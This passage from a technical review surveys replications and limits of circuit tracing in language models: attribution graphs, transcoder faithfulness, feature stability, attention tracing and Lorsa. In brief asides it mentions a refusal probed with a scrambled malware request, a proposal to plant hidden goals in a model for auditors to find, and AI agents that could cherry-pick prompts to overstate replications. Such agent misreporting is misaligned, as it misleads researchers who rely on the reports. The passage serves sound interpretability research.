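There is also a risk of counting only the successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that "in many cases" there are so many error nodes that researchers cannot trace the important circuits, but they do not say how many prompts this affected. The published examples therefore show what the method can find, but not how often it works on a new prompt.

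### Detecting mistakes in reasoning

Some groups have used the tools for new purposes, which tests them in a different way. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) asked whether one can tell from the shape of an attribution graph that a model has made a mistake. They trained PLTs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had the model solve problems step by step.

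For each step, the team computed a graph with circuit-tracer, pruned it and summarised it in numbers, including how many features remained, how strongly they were active, which layers they were in and how densely they were connected. A classifier then used the numbers to predict whether the step was correct. The numbers did not include what the features meant, so the test did not depend on how anyone had labelled them.

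The problems were logical expressions, arithmetic and school maths word problems from GSM8K. A program checked the steps in the first two sets. A larger Llama model judged the GSM8K steps, and people reviewed a substantial share of its judgements. The team compared the classifier with ten other methods that used the model's output probabilities or internal activations.

The ranking score in the table is the percent chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 50. False alarms are the share of correct steps that a method flags when it is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones. The comparison columns give the best result on each measure among the other ten methods.

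| Problems | Ranking score, graphs | Ranking score, best other | False alarms, graphs | False alarms, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79% | 88% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37% | 63% |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 62.6 | 80% | 86% |

The graphs contain information about errors, especially in arithmetic. But on GSM8K, catching nearly all the wrong steps would also mean flagging four out of five correct steps. The team also thinks the method takes too much computation for everyday checking.

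Some of the other methods may have been weak baselines. Two were classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, and they scored only about 54 on arithmetic, barely better than guessing. A better-trained classifier might reduce the graphs' advantage.

The patterns that marked an error differed between kinds of problem, so the team did not find a general sign of bad reasoning. In exploratory tests, they also corrected faulty steps by changing individual transcoder features. These corrections are more direct evidence that the features affect reasoning than the classifier's scores, which could reflect only correlation. Neither result tests Anthropic's claim about unfaithful reasoning, because a correct written step may not be how the model reached its answer, and a wrong step may accurately describe a faulty calculation.

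### Tracing a model that reads images

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extended circuit-tracer to prompts that contain images. It used Gemma 3 4B, which converts each image into 256 tokens and processes them together with the text. Training PLTs on a mixture of text and images took about 60 hours on eight H100s.

One experiment closely resembles the swap between Texas and California. The team gave the model a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet". They suppressed middle-layer features for the appearance of Mars and activated features for Earth found in another graph. Later features and the model's answer changed to Earth, so the same kind of intervention can work when the information comes from an image.

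Other results are more tentative. When a picture showed the sum 1 + 2, the middle layers contained visual features for "3". The team also found features for ranges of digits and for modular arithmetic, similar to those Anthropic had reported for text. But they say it is hard to distinguish features that perform a calculation from features that represent its result.

Yang and colleagues also investigated why the model fails to recognise a sixth finger in a picture of a hand. Their graphs suggest that general "hand" features strongly activate features for "five" and outweigh those that could count the fingers. This is broadly a hallucination, but it has little in common with Haiku's tendency to invent facts about people.

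Yang and colleagues ran their interventions on the model with its MLPs replaced by transcoders and judged the results by reading the outputs. They give no success rates, and the original model might respond differently to the same interventions. The work was also slow. A graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on an H100, and collecting examples to explain about 1,000 features took 20 GPU-hours. People then had to group the features by hand.

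### Replication by AI agents

AI coding agents can now carry out some replications. Zach Goldfine's MechInterp-Replication provides instructions and software for doing this. A user asks an agent such as Claude Code or Codex to replicate a paper on an open-weight model. The agent runs the experiments and submits the results to the project as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before accepting. According to Lin and colleagues, MechInterp-Replication works even on a MacBook.

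Goldfine's first example was a draft replication of *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). That Anthropic paper, published on 2 April, describes internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. By 21 April, only 19 days later, Goldfine's draft covered six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It is not a replication of circuit tracing, and Goldfine was still inviting corrections.

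The harness is also meant to check the results. Lin and colleagues welcome its standard tables and validation, and they link to a review of the emotions draft. They hope future versions will produce code and notebooks as well as data and written reports, so that others can quickly rerun a replication. They also hope for a comparison with replications by people, which would help show how much to trust the agents' verdicts.

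*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) describes a similar system for papers that apply machine learning to scientific problems. In 12 runs on four papers, the agents matched all 158 results they had set out to reproduce. But repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets and used different rules for accepting evidence, which makes the perfect score less convincing. Some runs also came closer to the published numbers than others.

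Circuit tracing leaves even more room for such choices, since an agent could pick a favourable prompt, group the features to fit the expected answer and strengthen an intervention until it works. A reviewer who reads only the final report would probably not notice. *MechEvalAgent* therefore proposes checking the code and experiments of interpretability agents as well as their reports. Fixing the prompts, pruning thresholds and intervention strengths in advance would prevent much of the problem for attribution graphs.

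### Findings and verdicts

The table covers findings that were already published when other researchers tested them, and leaves out the new applications to reasoning errors and images.

| Finding | Original model | Reproduction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sparse autoencoder finds interpretable features | One-layer Anthropic model | Open one-layer model | Reproduced, but with far more features that were almost never active |
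| Crosscoder features form three groups | Anthropic base and chat models | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | Reproduced, with an unexplained imbalance between the models |
| Two-step recall passes through the state | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 2 2B, with CLTs and PLTs | Reproduced, alongside shortcut paths |
| Meaning and output language have separate features | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-1B and small multilingual models | Largely reproduced; not in 4-layer models, and switching languages worked only partly |
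| A circuit chooses a later year | GPT-2 | GPT-2, with CLTs | Relevant features found, but a different picture of the circuit |
| The model plans a rhyme in advance | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen3, up to 14 billion parameters | Partly reproduced; planning was seldom far ahead |
| General features for harmful requests lead to refusal | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No systematic circuit study by November 2025 | Open |
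| Familiar names suppress a default refusal to answer | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The six-finger study concerns a different mechanism | Open |
| Written reasoning can hide how the model found its answer | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No systematic circuit study by November 2025 | Open |
| The model has internal representations of emotions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Six open-weight models, by an AI agent | Draft only |

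## How can one tell whether a graph describes the model's own mechanism?

The local replacement model matches the original model's output by construction, so the match is not evidence that both models compute the output in the same way. Researchers call a graph mechanistically faithful if the steps it shows are ones the original model takes. To test this, they change something inside the original model and compare its response with the graph's prediction.

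Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, traces the problem to the switch from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what a set of activations contains, so an accurate and readable one may be awkward for studying computation but will not mislead. A transcoder replaces a computation, and it can produce the same result by a different procedure, just as different algorithms can sort the same list. Its procedure can differ from the model's only to a limited extent, because each transcoder has to match the model's real activations after a single nonlinear step.

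A transcoder can go wrong even within one step. Olah used a layer that outputs the absolute value of each number it receives:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned these two parts for each number. Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs copies of one vector, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this vector and produced the whole output for it, although the layer itself processes the vector in the same way as any other. One active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three, so training favours memorising repeated inputs. Web text contains many repeated passages, so transcoders could also memorise inputs in practice, but Olah presents the result as very preliminary.

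He also tried a remedy. A layer's Jacobian $J$ describes how each output responds to a small change in each input, so it reflects how the layer works as well as what it outputs. Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians, which a program can estimate cheaply with random vectors $v$ whose entries are independent and have unit variance:

$$\left\|J_{MLP} - J_{TC}\right\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\left\|J_{MLP}\,v - J_{TC}\,v\right\|^2.$$

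The memorised feature disappeared, but some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model, where superposition probably blurs the Jacobian.

### Anthropic's perturbation tests

In one test of their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This supports using influence to decide what to prune.

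They also measured how switching off one feature changed later ones. The Spearman correlation between the graph's influence scores and the measured effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both rank all feature pairs identically. Few pairs had a large influence score and no measured effect, or the reverse. But the comparison used absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the graph was right about which features excite others and which suppress them.

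The most demanding test compared how the internal states of the local replacement model and the original model changed after the same disturbance, with attention patterns frozen in both. One layer after the disturbance, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew with each later layer. The direction of the response drifted gradually, while its size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size.

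Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, so adding features does not solve the problem. PLTs matched the direction of the response about as well as CLTs. They had a smaller error one layer after the disturbance, but the error then accumulated slightly faster in the largest PLTs. A graph is therefore most reliable for effects a few layers away, and a long chain of features needs to be tested separately.

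*DifFRACT* applied a similar check to graphs for three image-generation models by switching off single features in the original models. The median Spearman correlations were 0.57, 0.64 and 0.69, somewhat below Anthropic's figure for language models, though the two tests differ in detail.

### What an intervention can establish

Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites feature B, which excites feature C, which promotes a word. A researcher who suppresses A will almost certainly see B fall, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of A on B depends only on the fixed weights that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say this effect comes "for free". Whether C and the word also respond is more informative, because that depends on what the original model does with the change in B.

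Intervention results are harder to interpret because they depend on the strength of the intervention. Setting a feature to zero often has little effect on the output, so researchers set it to a negative multiple of its value or raise it well above its usual range. In the graph for the "NDAG" acronym, reversing the single feature for "say a word with A in second place" hardly affected the output, but setting it to −5 times its value did. Ameisen and colleagues think large changes are necessary because the chosen features capture only part of a mechanism. A large change can also push the model into a state it would never enter by itself, where its response may not reflect how it normally works. Results at several strengths, including zero, would help readers judge which explanation is more likely.

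The result also depends on the range of layers patched. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and adding its vector at each of them could count the same effect twice. Constrained patching avoids this, but it also blocks indirect effects within the chosen range. If the range reached the last layer, the experiment would not test how the model responds. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes success more likely.

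Researchers can instead use the graph to predict where an intervention should work. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mainly through groups in layer 13 and beyond, so their effect should level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the intervention's range extends towards the output. A prediction this specific can easily fail, so it is a better test than the best result from several attempts. Researchers can also fix their criteria beforehand. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, the study of planning in Qwen3 counted a feature as a planning feature only if it predicted a word before the model wrote it and had a causal effect on that word.

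An intervention can seem to confirm a graph in more detail than it does. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in "36+59=", the output changed from 95 to 98. The new last digit matches 9 + 9, as if the model had replaced the 6 with a 9. If it worked that way, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, for 6 + 6, but it gave 91. The experiment supports a separate route for the last digit, but it doesn't show that the model substitutes one number for another.

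### What the graph leaves out

Even a good dictionary leaves much of the computation in error nodes. With the best of Zhuo and colleagues' Qwen CLTs, about 38% of the influence on the output came from error nodes.

The average hides complete failures. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled letters and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not tell what had activated the refusal features. The dictionary would be expected to do badly on a prompt so unlike ordinary text, but attempts to get around a model's safeguards are often unusual in this way, and they are among the cases researchers most want to understand. In the published case studies, the team found interesting mechanisms despite the error nodes, and it describes the circuits as partial.

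A graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. When Haiku answers a question about a familiar person, for example, the suppressed "can't answer" features don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin". Researchers need some idea of what to compare, so they lose part of the method's advantage of letting them explore without a hypothesis.

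### Would another training run give the same features?

The random seed sets the weights from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They matched each feature in one SAE to a counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if both its encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on an MLP in the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%.

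The share of features without a match fell only slowly as more SAEs were compared. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still had no match in the other eight. A larger share matched when the SAEs had fewer features or were trained for longer. The share was also higher for SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty than for those with TopK, even at the same sparsity, so TopK may give less repeatable features although it is the easiest activation function to tune.

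Features without a match in the second SAE are often interpretable. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a detection test. Its nearest counterpart in the second SAE was almost unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up a model's activations, rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

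Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give reasons to be less pessimistic. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because they used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and compared only decoder vectors. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

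Removing the unstable features damaged the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. The unstable features mostly responded to punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. As a group, they covered much the same subspace of the activations in each run, so different runs seem to divide one region in different ways rather than find unrelated features. The team built a more stable SAE, with almost the usual reconstruction quality, by pooling features from several runs and keeping those that recurred most.

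If transcoders behave like these SAEs, the most influential nodes in a graph may be more repeatable than the 30% figure suggests. This is a guess, because both studies used SAEs, and a feature that matters little on average could still be decisive for one prompt. No one appears to have published a comparison of the graphs produced by sets of transcoders trained from different seeds.

The comparisons available in 2026 vary something else. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built circuits from SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, then repeated the search with a new random sample of example texts. Of the edges found in either search, 77% appeared in both for toxicity and 58% for sycophancy. If the two sycophancy circuits are the same size, each shares about 73% of its edges with the other. The steering vectors computed from the circuits were much more similar, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, because averaging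 over many features hides differences between individual edges. Claims about groups of features are therefore safer than claims about particular edges.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier work by Méloux and colleagues, who found that the circuit-finding method EAP-IG could give substantially different results from run to run on the same data. The paper's method repeats the search on many randomly reduced versions of the data and keeps a component only if it appears often enough. In tests on image classification, circuits from independent runs overlapped by 97% on average. A similar filter could help with attribution graphs, but agreement between runs shows only that a result is repeatable, since a biased method can give the same wrong answer every time.

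Graphs also vary with the person who groups their nodes into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues did not try to measure the quality of their supernodes and left readers to judge it. Patel and colleagues compared human groups with automatic ones, but that comparison does not show how often two people would group the same graph the same way.

### Readable features in an untrained model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. Although these models had learned nothing, in many settings the SAEs had reconstruction and automated interpretation scores similar to those for trained models. A random network's activations still depend on the words in its input, so a sparse dictionary can find features for words and simple patterns.

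A good average score for feature descriptions is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found anything the model learned to compute. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing scores with those from a randomised model and measuring how abstract the features are. For circuit tracing, the comparison would require training transcoders on a randomised copy of the model. A group using PLTs could train them for just a few layers to reduce the computation.

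Intervention tests are less vulnerable to this objection. A random model contains no information about state capitals, so swapping Texas features for California features, which worked in Gemma, would succeed there only by chance. For these tests, changing an equal number of random features in the same layers, as Birardi and Paulo did, is a more important control than testing a random model.

### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

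The most specific objection to CLTs comes from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post based on a one-week research project. The machine-learning conference ICML has since listed a paper with the same title, and its abstract still calls the evidence from real language models preliminary.

The team built a small network by hand so that they would know exactly how it worked. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

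$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second layer has one neuron, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The sum e+f+g+h reaches 2, making i equal to 1, only if both pairs differ. The network cannot compute the answer without the intermediate values.

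A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer formed a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the input combinations that make the statement true, and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph from this CLT would show a single step where the network takes two. A PLT's first-layer features cannot write to the second layer's output, so a PLT trained on the same network learned second-layer features that read the intermediate values.

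The loss function encourages the shortcut because an active feature can write to more layers with almost no increase in the penalty. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and decoder vectors of length 1 for four layers. The concatenation of these vectors has length $\sqrt{4} = 2$. A penalty proportional to length would be 2 for this feature and 4 for four separate single-layer features. Anthropic's tanh penalty, with $c = 4$, would be about 1 and 4. TopK limits only the number of active features, so extra decoder vectors don't count toward the limit.

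Two measurements suggest that the effect extends to language models. In a JumpReLU CLT for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while similarly trained PLTs had about the same number in each layer. The team also compared published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on 60 prompts (45 according to a figure caption). Features in the first two layers made nearly all the contribution to the top output in the CLT graphs, while in the PLT graphs the contribution built up steadily across the model.

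PLT and CLT graphs can explain the same prediction differently. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence, Gemma predicts "sell". The PLT graph combined features for words related to selling with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were also active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The team found no counterpart in the CLT graph, which suggested that the model had simply memorised the licence.

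This is good evidence that the CLT missed something real, but the team acknowledges that nobody knows the correct circuit for Gemma. The model could rely on memory for this passage, and the PLT graph could be wrong about how much the verb features contribute. CLTs also don't always skip intermediate steps. Hanna and colleagues used a CLT for the same model and found Texas features between Dallas and Austin.

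Ameisen and colleagues had already described a similar trade-off. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their PLT graph had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT merged into features in layer 1. The CLT graph is easier to read, and one missing feature is less likely to break the chain. But the PLT graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another from layer to layer, and if the model does this, the CLT graph hides it.

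A researcher can check a suspicious shortcut by blocking the earlier layer's effect on the later one in the original model. If the behaviour disappears, the later layer was using an intermediate result. Tracing the same prompt with PLTs is easier and can show where to look.

The proposed fixes are less certain. The LessWrong post favours adding up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result. A commenter who tried this on CLTs for Qwen3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. The tanh may be the reason, because in the example above the penalty would still be about 1 for a total length of 4. Applying the tanh to each layer separately and adding the results would give a penalty of about 4. Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers. With a limit of five, an 80-layer model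 would need at most 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240, so training would also take less compute.

### Addition: a helix or a lookup table?

Two groups have described how language models add numbers, and their accounts look very different. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers along a helix-like curve. A number's position around the helix gives its remainder after division by, for example, 10, and its position along the helix gives its size. The model can add last digits by adding angles. If a full turn stands for 10, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5.

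Attribution graphs show no helix. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Similar features cover other pairs of digits. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure, because training rewards them for preserving information but not the relations between points.

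There is also a mathematical reason for the lookup features. A feature's preactivation is a constant plus separate contributions from the two numbers, so

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4).$$

If a feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature will therefore also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no single feature can detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers, and an intermediate step is necessary. The same constraint applies to the model's own neurons, so lookup features are not necessarily an artifact of the transcoder.

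The two accounts may be partly compatible. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as coarse and fine versions of the calculation that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe, but some features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, do not fit the helix. Olah distinguishes wrong explanations from correct but needlessly complicated ones, such as those that approximate a smooth shape with many separate features. The feature-based explanation of addition may be mostly of the second kind. If so, the features would still predict what the model does on the prompts studied, but they would not show the simpler rule behind it.

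### One prompt is not an algorithm

An attribution graph is like a record of one run of a program. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. Even a simple behaviour can involve different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

Comparing graphs from many prompts can reveal which features they share. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the features behind linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept such as toxicity from a model's activations. Across 100 prompts, the graphs differed mostly in their less important features. The features that best predicted a probe's result appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Part of that gap is expected because a feature that rarely appears cannot predict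 much.

Another approach uses only the part of each edge that depends on the trained weights, not the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest connections made no sense, because they linked features that are never active together and so never affect each other. When they restricted the analysis to features active on two-digit additions, most of the connections became interpretable. This restriction works when researchers can list every possible problem, but they cannot list every prompt relevant to a behaviour such as refusal.

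### Benchmarks

Most benchmarks in this area test dictionaries rather than graphs. SAEBench applies the same measures, including automated interpretation, to different SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues used it on their GPT-2 SAEs and found that stable features were 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have descriptions with perfect scores. The SAE they built from pooled features was competitive with an ordinary one. Paulo and Belrose cite a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues in which JumpReLU and TopK SAEs split general features into narrower ones more often than ReLU SAEs did.

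Nobody knows a real model's true features, so SynthSAEBench-16k generates activations from about 16,000 artificial ones, and researchers can check which of them an SAE recovers. Lin and colleagues published results for five SAE designs in April 2026. A good result shows that a design can recover artificial features like these. It provides little evidence about transcoders, which also have to reproduce a computation, and such a test would not reveal the CLT shortcut.

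The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark is closer to circuit tracing because it covers methods for locating circuits and concepts in language models. But its circuits describe a whole task, while an attribution graph describes one prompt. A direct benchmark for attribution graphs would need networks with known multi-step circuits, like the XOR network but much larger.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest measuring understanding by its results. Researchers could give a model secret knowledge or a hidden goal and see whether a team using attribution graphs discovers it. They could also time how long a team takes to get from a surprising behaviour to a correct explanation, which would allow a fair comparison with methods that take less work, such as prompting.

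### What a replication report should state

A reader can check a replication only if the report includes the choices that affect its result:

| Part | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact revision, numerical precision, and the library that ran it |
| Dictionary | Type, exact version, number of features, average L0 and, if known, training seed |
| Prompt | Full text including special tokens, the output traced and its probability |
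| Graph | Limit on the number of features, node and edge thresholds, and both scores before and after pruning |
| Groups | The features in each supernode, who or what grouped them, and whether this happened before the interventions |
| Interventions | Old and new values, token positions, layer range, whether attention was frozen, and every setting tried |
| Controls | Results for random features and, where possible, for a second dictionary |
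| Failures | How many prompts the team tried, how it chose them, and which ones gave no usable graph |

The unpruned graph file and a Neuronpedia link can supply much of this.

Published work most often lacks the item in the last row. Ameisen and colleagues set a partial example by linking to graphs for a random sample of their evaluation prompts, alongside prompts they wrote themselves, so readers can see what the method produces on examples nobody picked. A replication could fix a list of prompts in advance and report how many gave a graph that people could follow, how many of those passed an intervention test, and how many failed because of error nodes.

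## Can the pipeline also explain attention?

The standard pipeline explains only part of what attention does. A graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the source token, because the program freezes the attention patterns before it computes any edges. Researchers at Anthropic and at Fudan University in Shanghai have found ways to explain the attention patterns too. Since April 2026, anyone has been able to try the Fudan method in a browser on one small model.

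### The two parts of an attention head

Every attention head combines two circuits. The query-key (QK) circuit determines how much weight each token gets. The output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head copies from those tokens. At position $c$, the head first computes a score for each position $c'$ up to and including its own:

$$s_{c,c'} = x_c^{T}\,W_{QK}\,x_{c'}.$$

Here $x_c$ is the query side and $x_{c'}$ the key side, and the formula omits a constant that rescales the scores. A softmax then turns the scores into the attention weights $\alpha_{c,c'}$, which add up to 1. The edges of an attribution graph include the OV circuit but are computed with these weights held fixed.

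For some tasks, understanding how the model reached its answer requires explaining its attention weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice question that asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered "B", and the original graph had a direct edge from "B" features on the token "B" to the output "B". That edge shows only that the model copied the letter from the right option. A question with the answer C would presumably give the same graph with a different letter. To learn how the model found the right option, a researcher has to explain the QK circuit.

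### Splitting an attention score among pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, start from the fact that the score is linear in the query side and linear in the key side. They train an SAE on the residual stream at each layer, which writes the stream as a sum of feature vectors $v_i$ with activations $a_i$, plus a bias and an error. Substituting this sum into the formula on both sides gives

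$$s_{c,c'} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,a'_j\; v_i^{T}\,W_{QK}\,v_j \;+\; \text{terms with biases and errors},$$

where $a'_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ on the key side. Suppose a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3, and the product $v_i^{T}W_{QK}v_j$ is 0.5. The pair then adds 3 to the score. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 such pairs, so the software lists them by size and the researcher reads the top of the list.

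The terms add up exactly to a token's attention score, but its attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. If options A, B and C have scores of 1, 3 and 1, and no other token matters, B gets 79% of the weight. If C's score rises to 3, B's share drops to 47%, although B's score has not changed. An explanation of why a head attended to B may therefore depend on what kept C's score low. Kamath and colleagues can compute the negative contributions at every position, but they still have to look for the important ones by hand.

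### Finding out which heads carried an edge

A model has many heads, so the researcher also needs to know which of them mattered for a given edge. This is hard to work out in a transcoder graph because an edge can skip several layers, and the information may pass through a different head in each. At each attention layer, the information can go through any head or stay in the residual stream, so in a model with 12 heads per layer, an edge that spans five attention layers has $13^5$, or about 371,000, possible routes. This count excludes the different tokens a route might visit on the way.

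Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by using SAE features at every layer as the nodes of the graph, so each edge crosses just one layer. The part of an edge that head $h$ carries from source $s$ to target $t$, which they call its head loading, is then

$$a_s\,a_t\left(v_t^{T}\,O_h V_h\,v_s\right)\alpha^h_{t,s},$$

where $O_hV_h$ is the head's OV matrix and $\alpha^h_{t,s}$ is the weight it gives to the source's position. The price is that attributions through the MLPs are only approximate, as in other circuits built from SAEs. The team had also tried two methods that represent attention with features of its own, but reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

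### What the scores showed in Haiku

In the multiple-choice example, a small group of heads carried the edges from option B. Their attention scores came largely from a "correct answer" feature on the key side. The heads tended to attend to correct answers in general, and did so more strongly when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. The team confirmed this mechanism by suppressing the feature on option B and adding it to A or C, which changed Haiku's answer. They could not determine how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

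Another prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". Researchers call this kind of copying "induction". The important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of these heads, Haiku predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally". The test required changing roughly 3–10% of all heads. When the team froze the attention patterns of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that later heads normally compensate for disabled ones.

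When a model was asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and another set did so if they did not match. This was the most surprising result, because the team had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did. Similar features fed the edges in both cases, so the ordinary graph could not explain why one edge led to "yes" and the other to "no". Swapping "yellow" for "red" on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also behaved differently for "18+5=23" and "18+6=23", so they may check several kinds of statement.

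These interventions are good evidence for the prompts tested, but the team chose those prompts itself, reports no success rate, and worked on a model that outsiders can't inspect. The team also labels heads by what they do on one prompt, though it expects them to do other things on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interactive tool for investigating heads, which could help with that problem.

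### Lorsa: a sparse dictionary for attention

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan replaced the attention layers themselves. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that attention heads have much the same problem as neurons, in that one behaviour can be spread over several heads and one head can mix several behaviours. They cite earlier attempts to interpret GPT-2's heads, which failed for more than 90% of them.

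Their replacement, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), has thousands of small heads per layer. Each reads a single direction $w_v^h$ from the residual stream and writes a single direction $w_o^h$:

$$z_c^h = \sum_{c'\le c}\alpha^h_{c,c'}\left(w_v^h\cdot x_{c'}\right), \qquad \hat{o}_c = \sum_{h\,\in\,\mathrm{TopK}} z_c^h\,w_o^h.$$

The number $z_c^h$ works like a feature's activation, and only the $K$ heads with the largest activations contribute to the output. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{o}_c$ and the original attention layer's output. Because $z_c^h$ is a sum over tokens, the software can display each token's contribution. He and colleagues call these contributions the z pattern. If a head gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two tokens with values of 5 and 1, its activation is 4.2, and 4.0 of that comes from the first token.

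The team trained Lorsa for every layer of two models, sampling from 800 million tokens for each:

| | Pythia 160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original attention | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

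Lorsa heads were about as easy to describe as SAE features. In 24 comparisons of automated interpretation scores on Pythia, Lorsa did significantly better in 6 and worse in 3, with no clear difference in 15. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads corresponded to behaviour spread over several original heads. When Llama computes 36 + 62, three Lorsa heads bring the first number to the final position. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for last digits from 4 to 6, and one for last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 fits all three.

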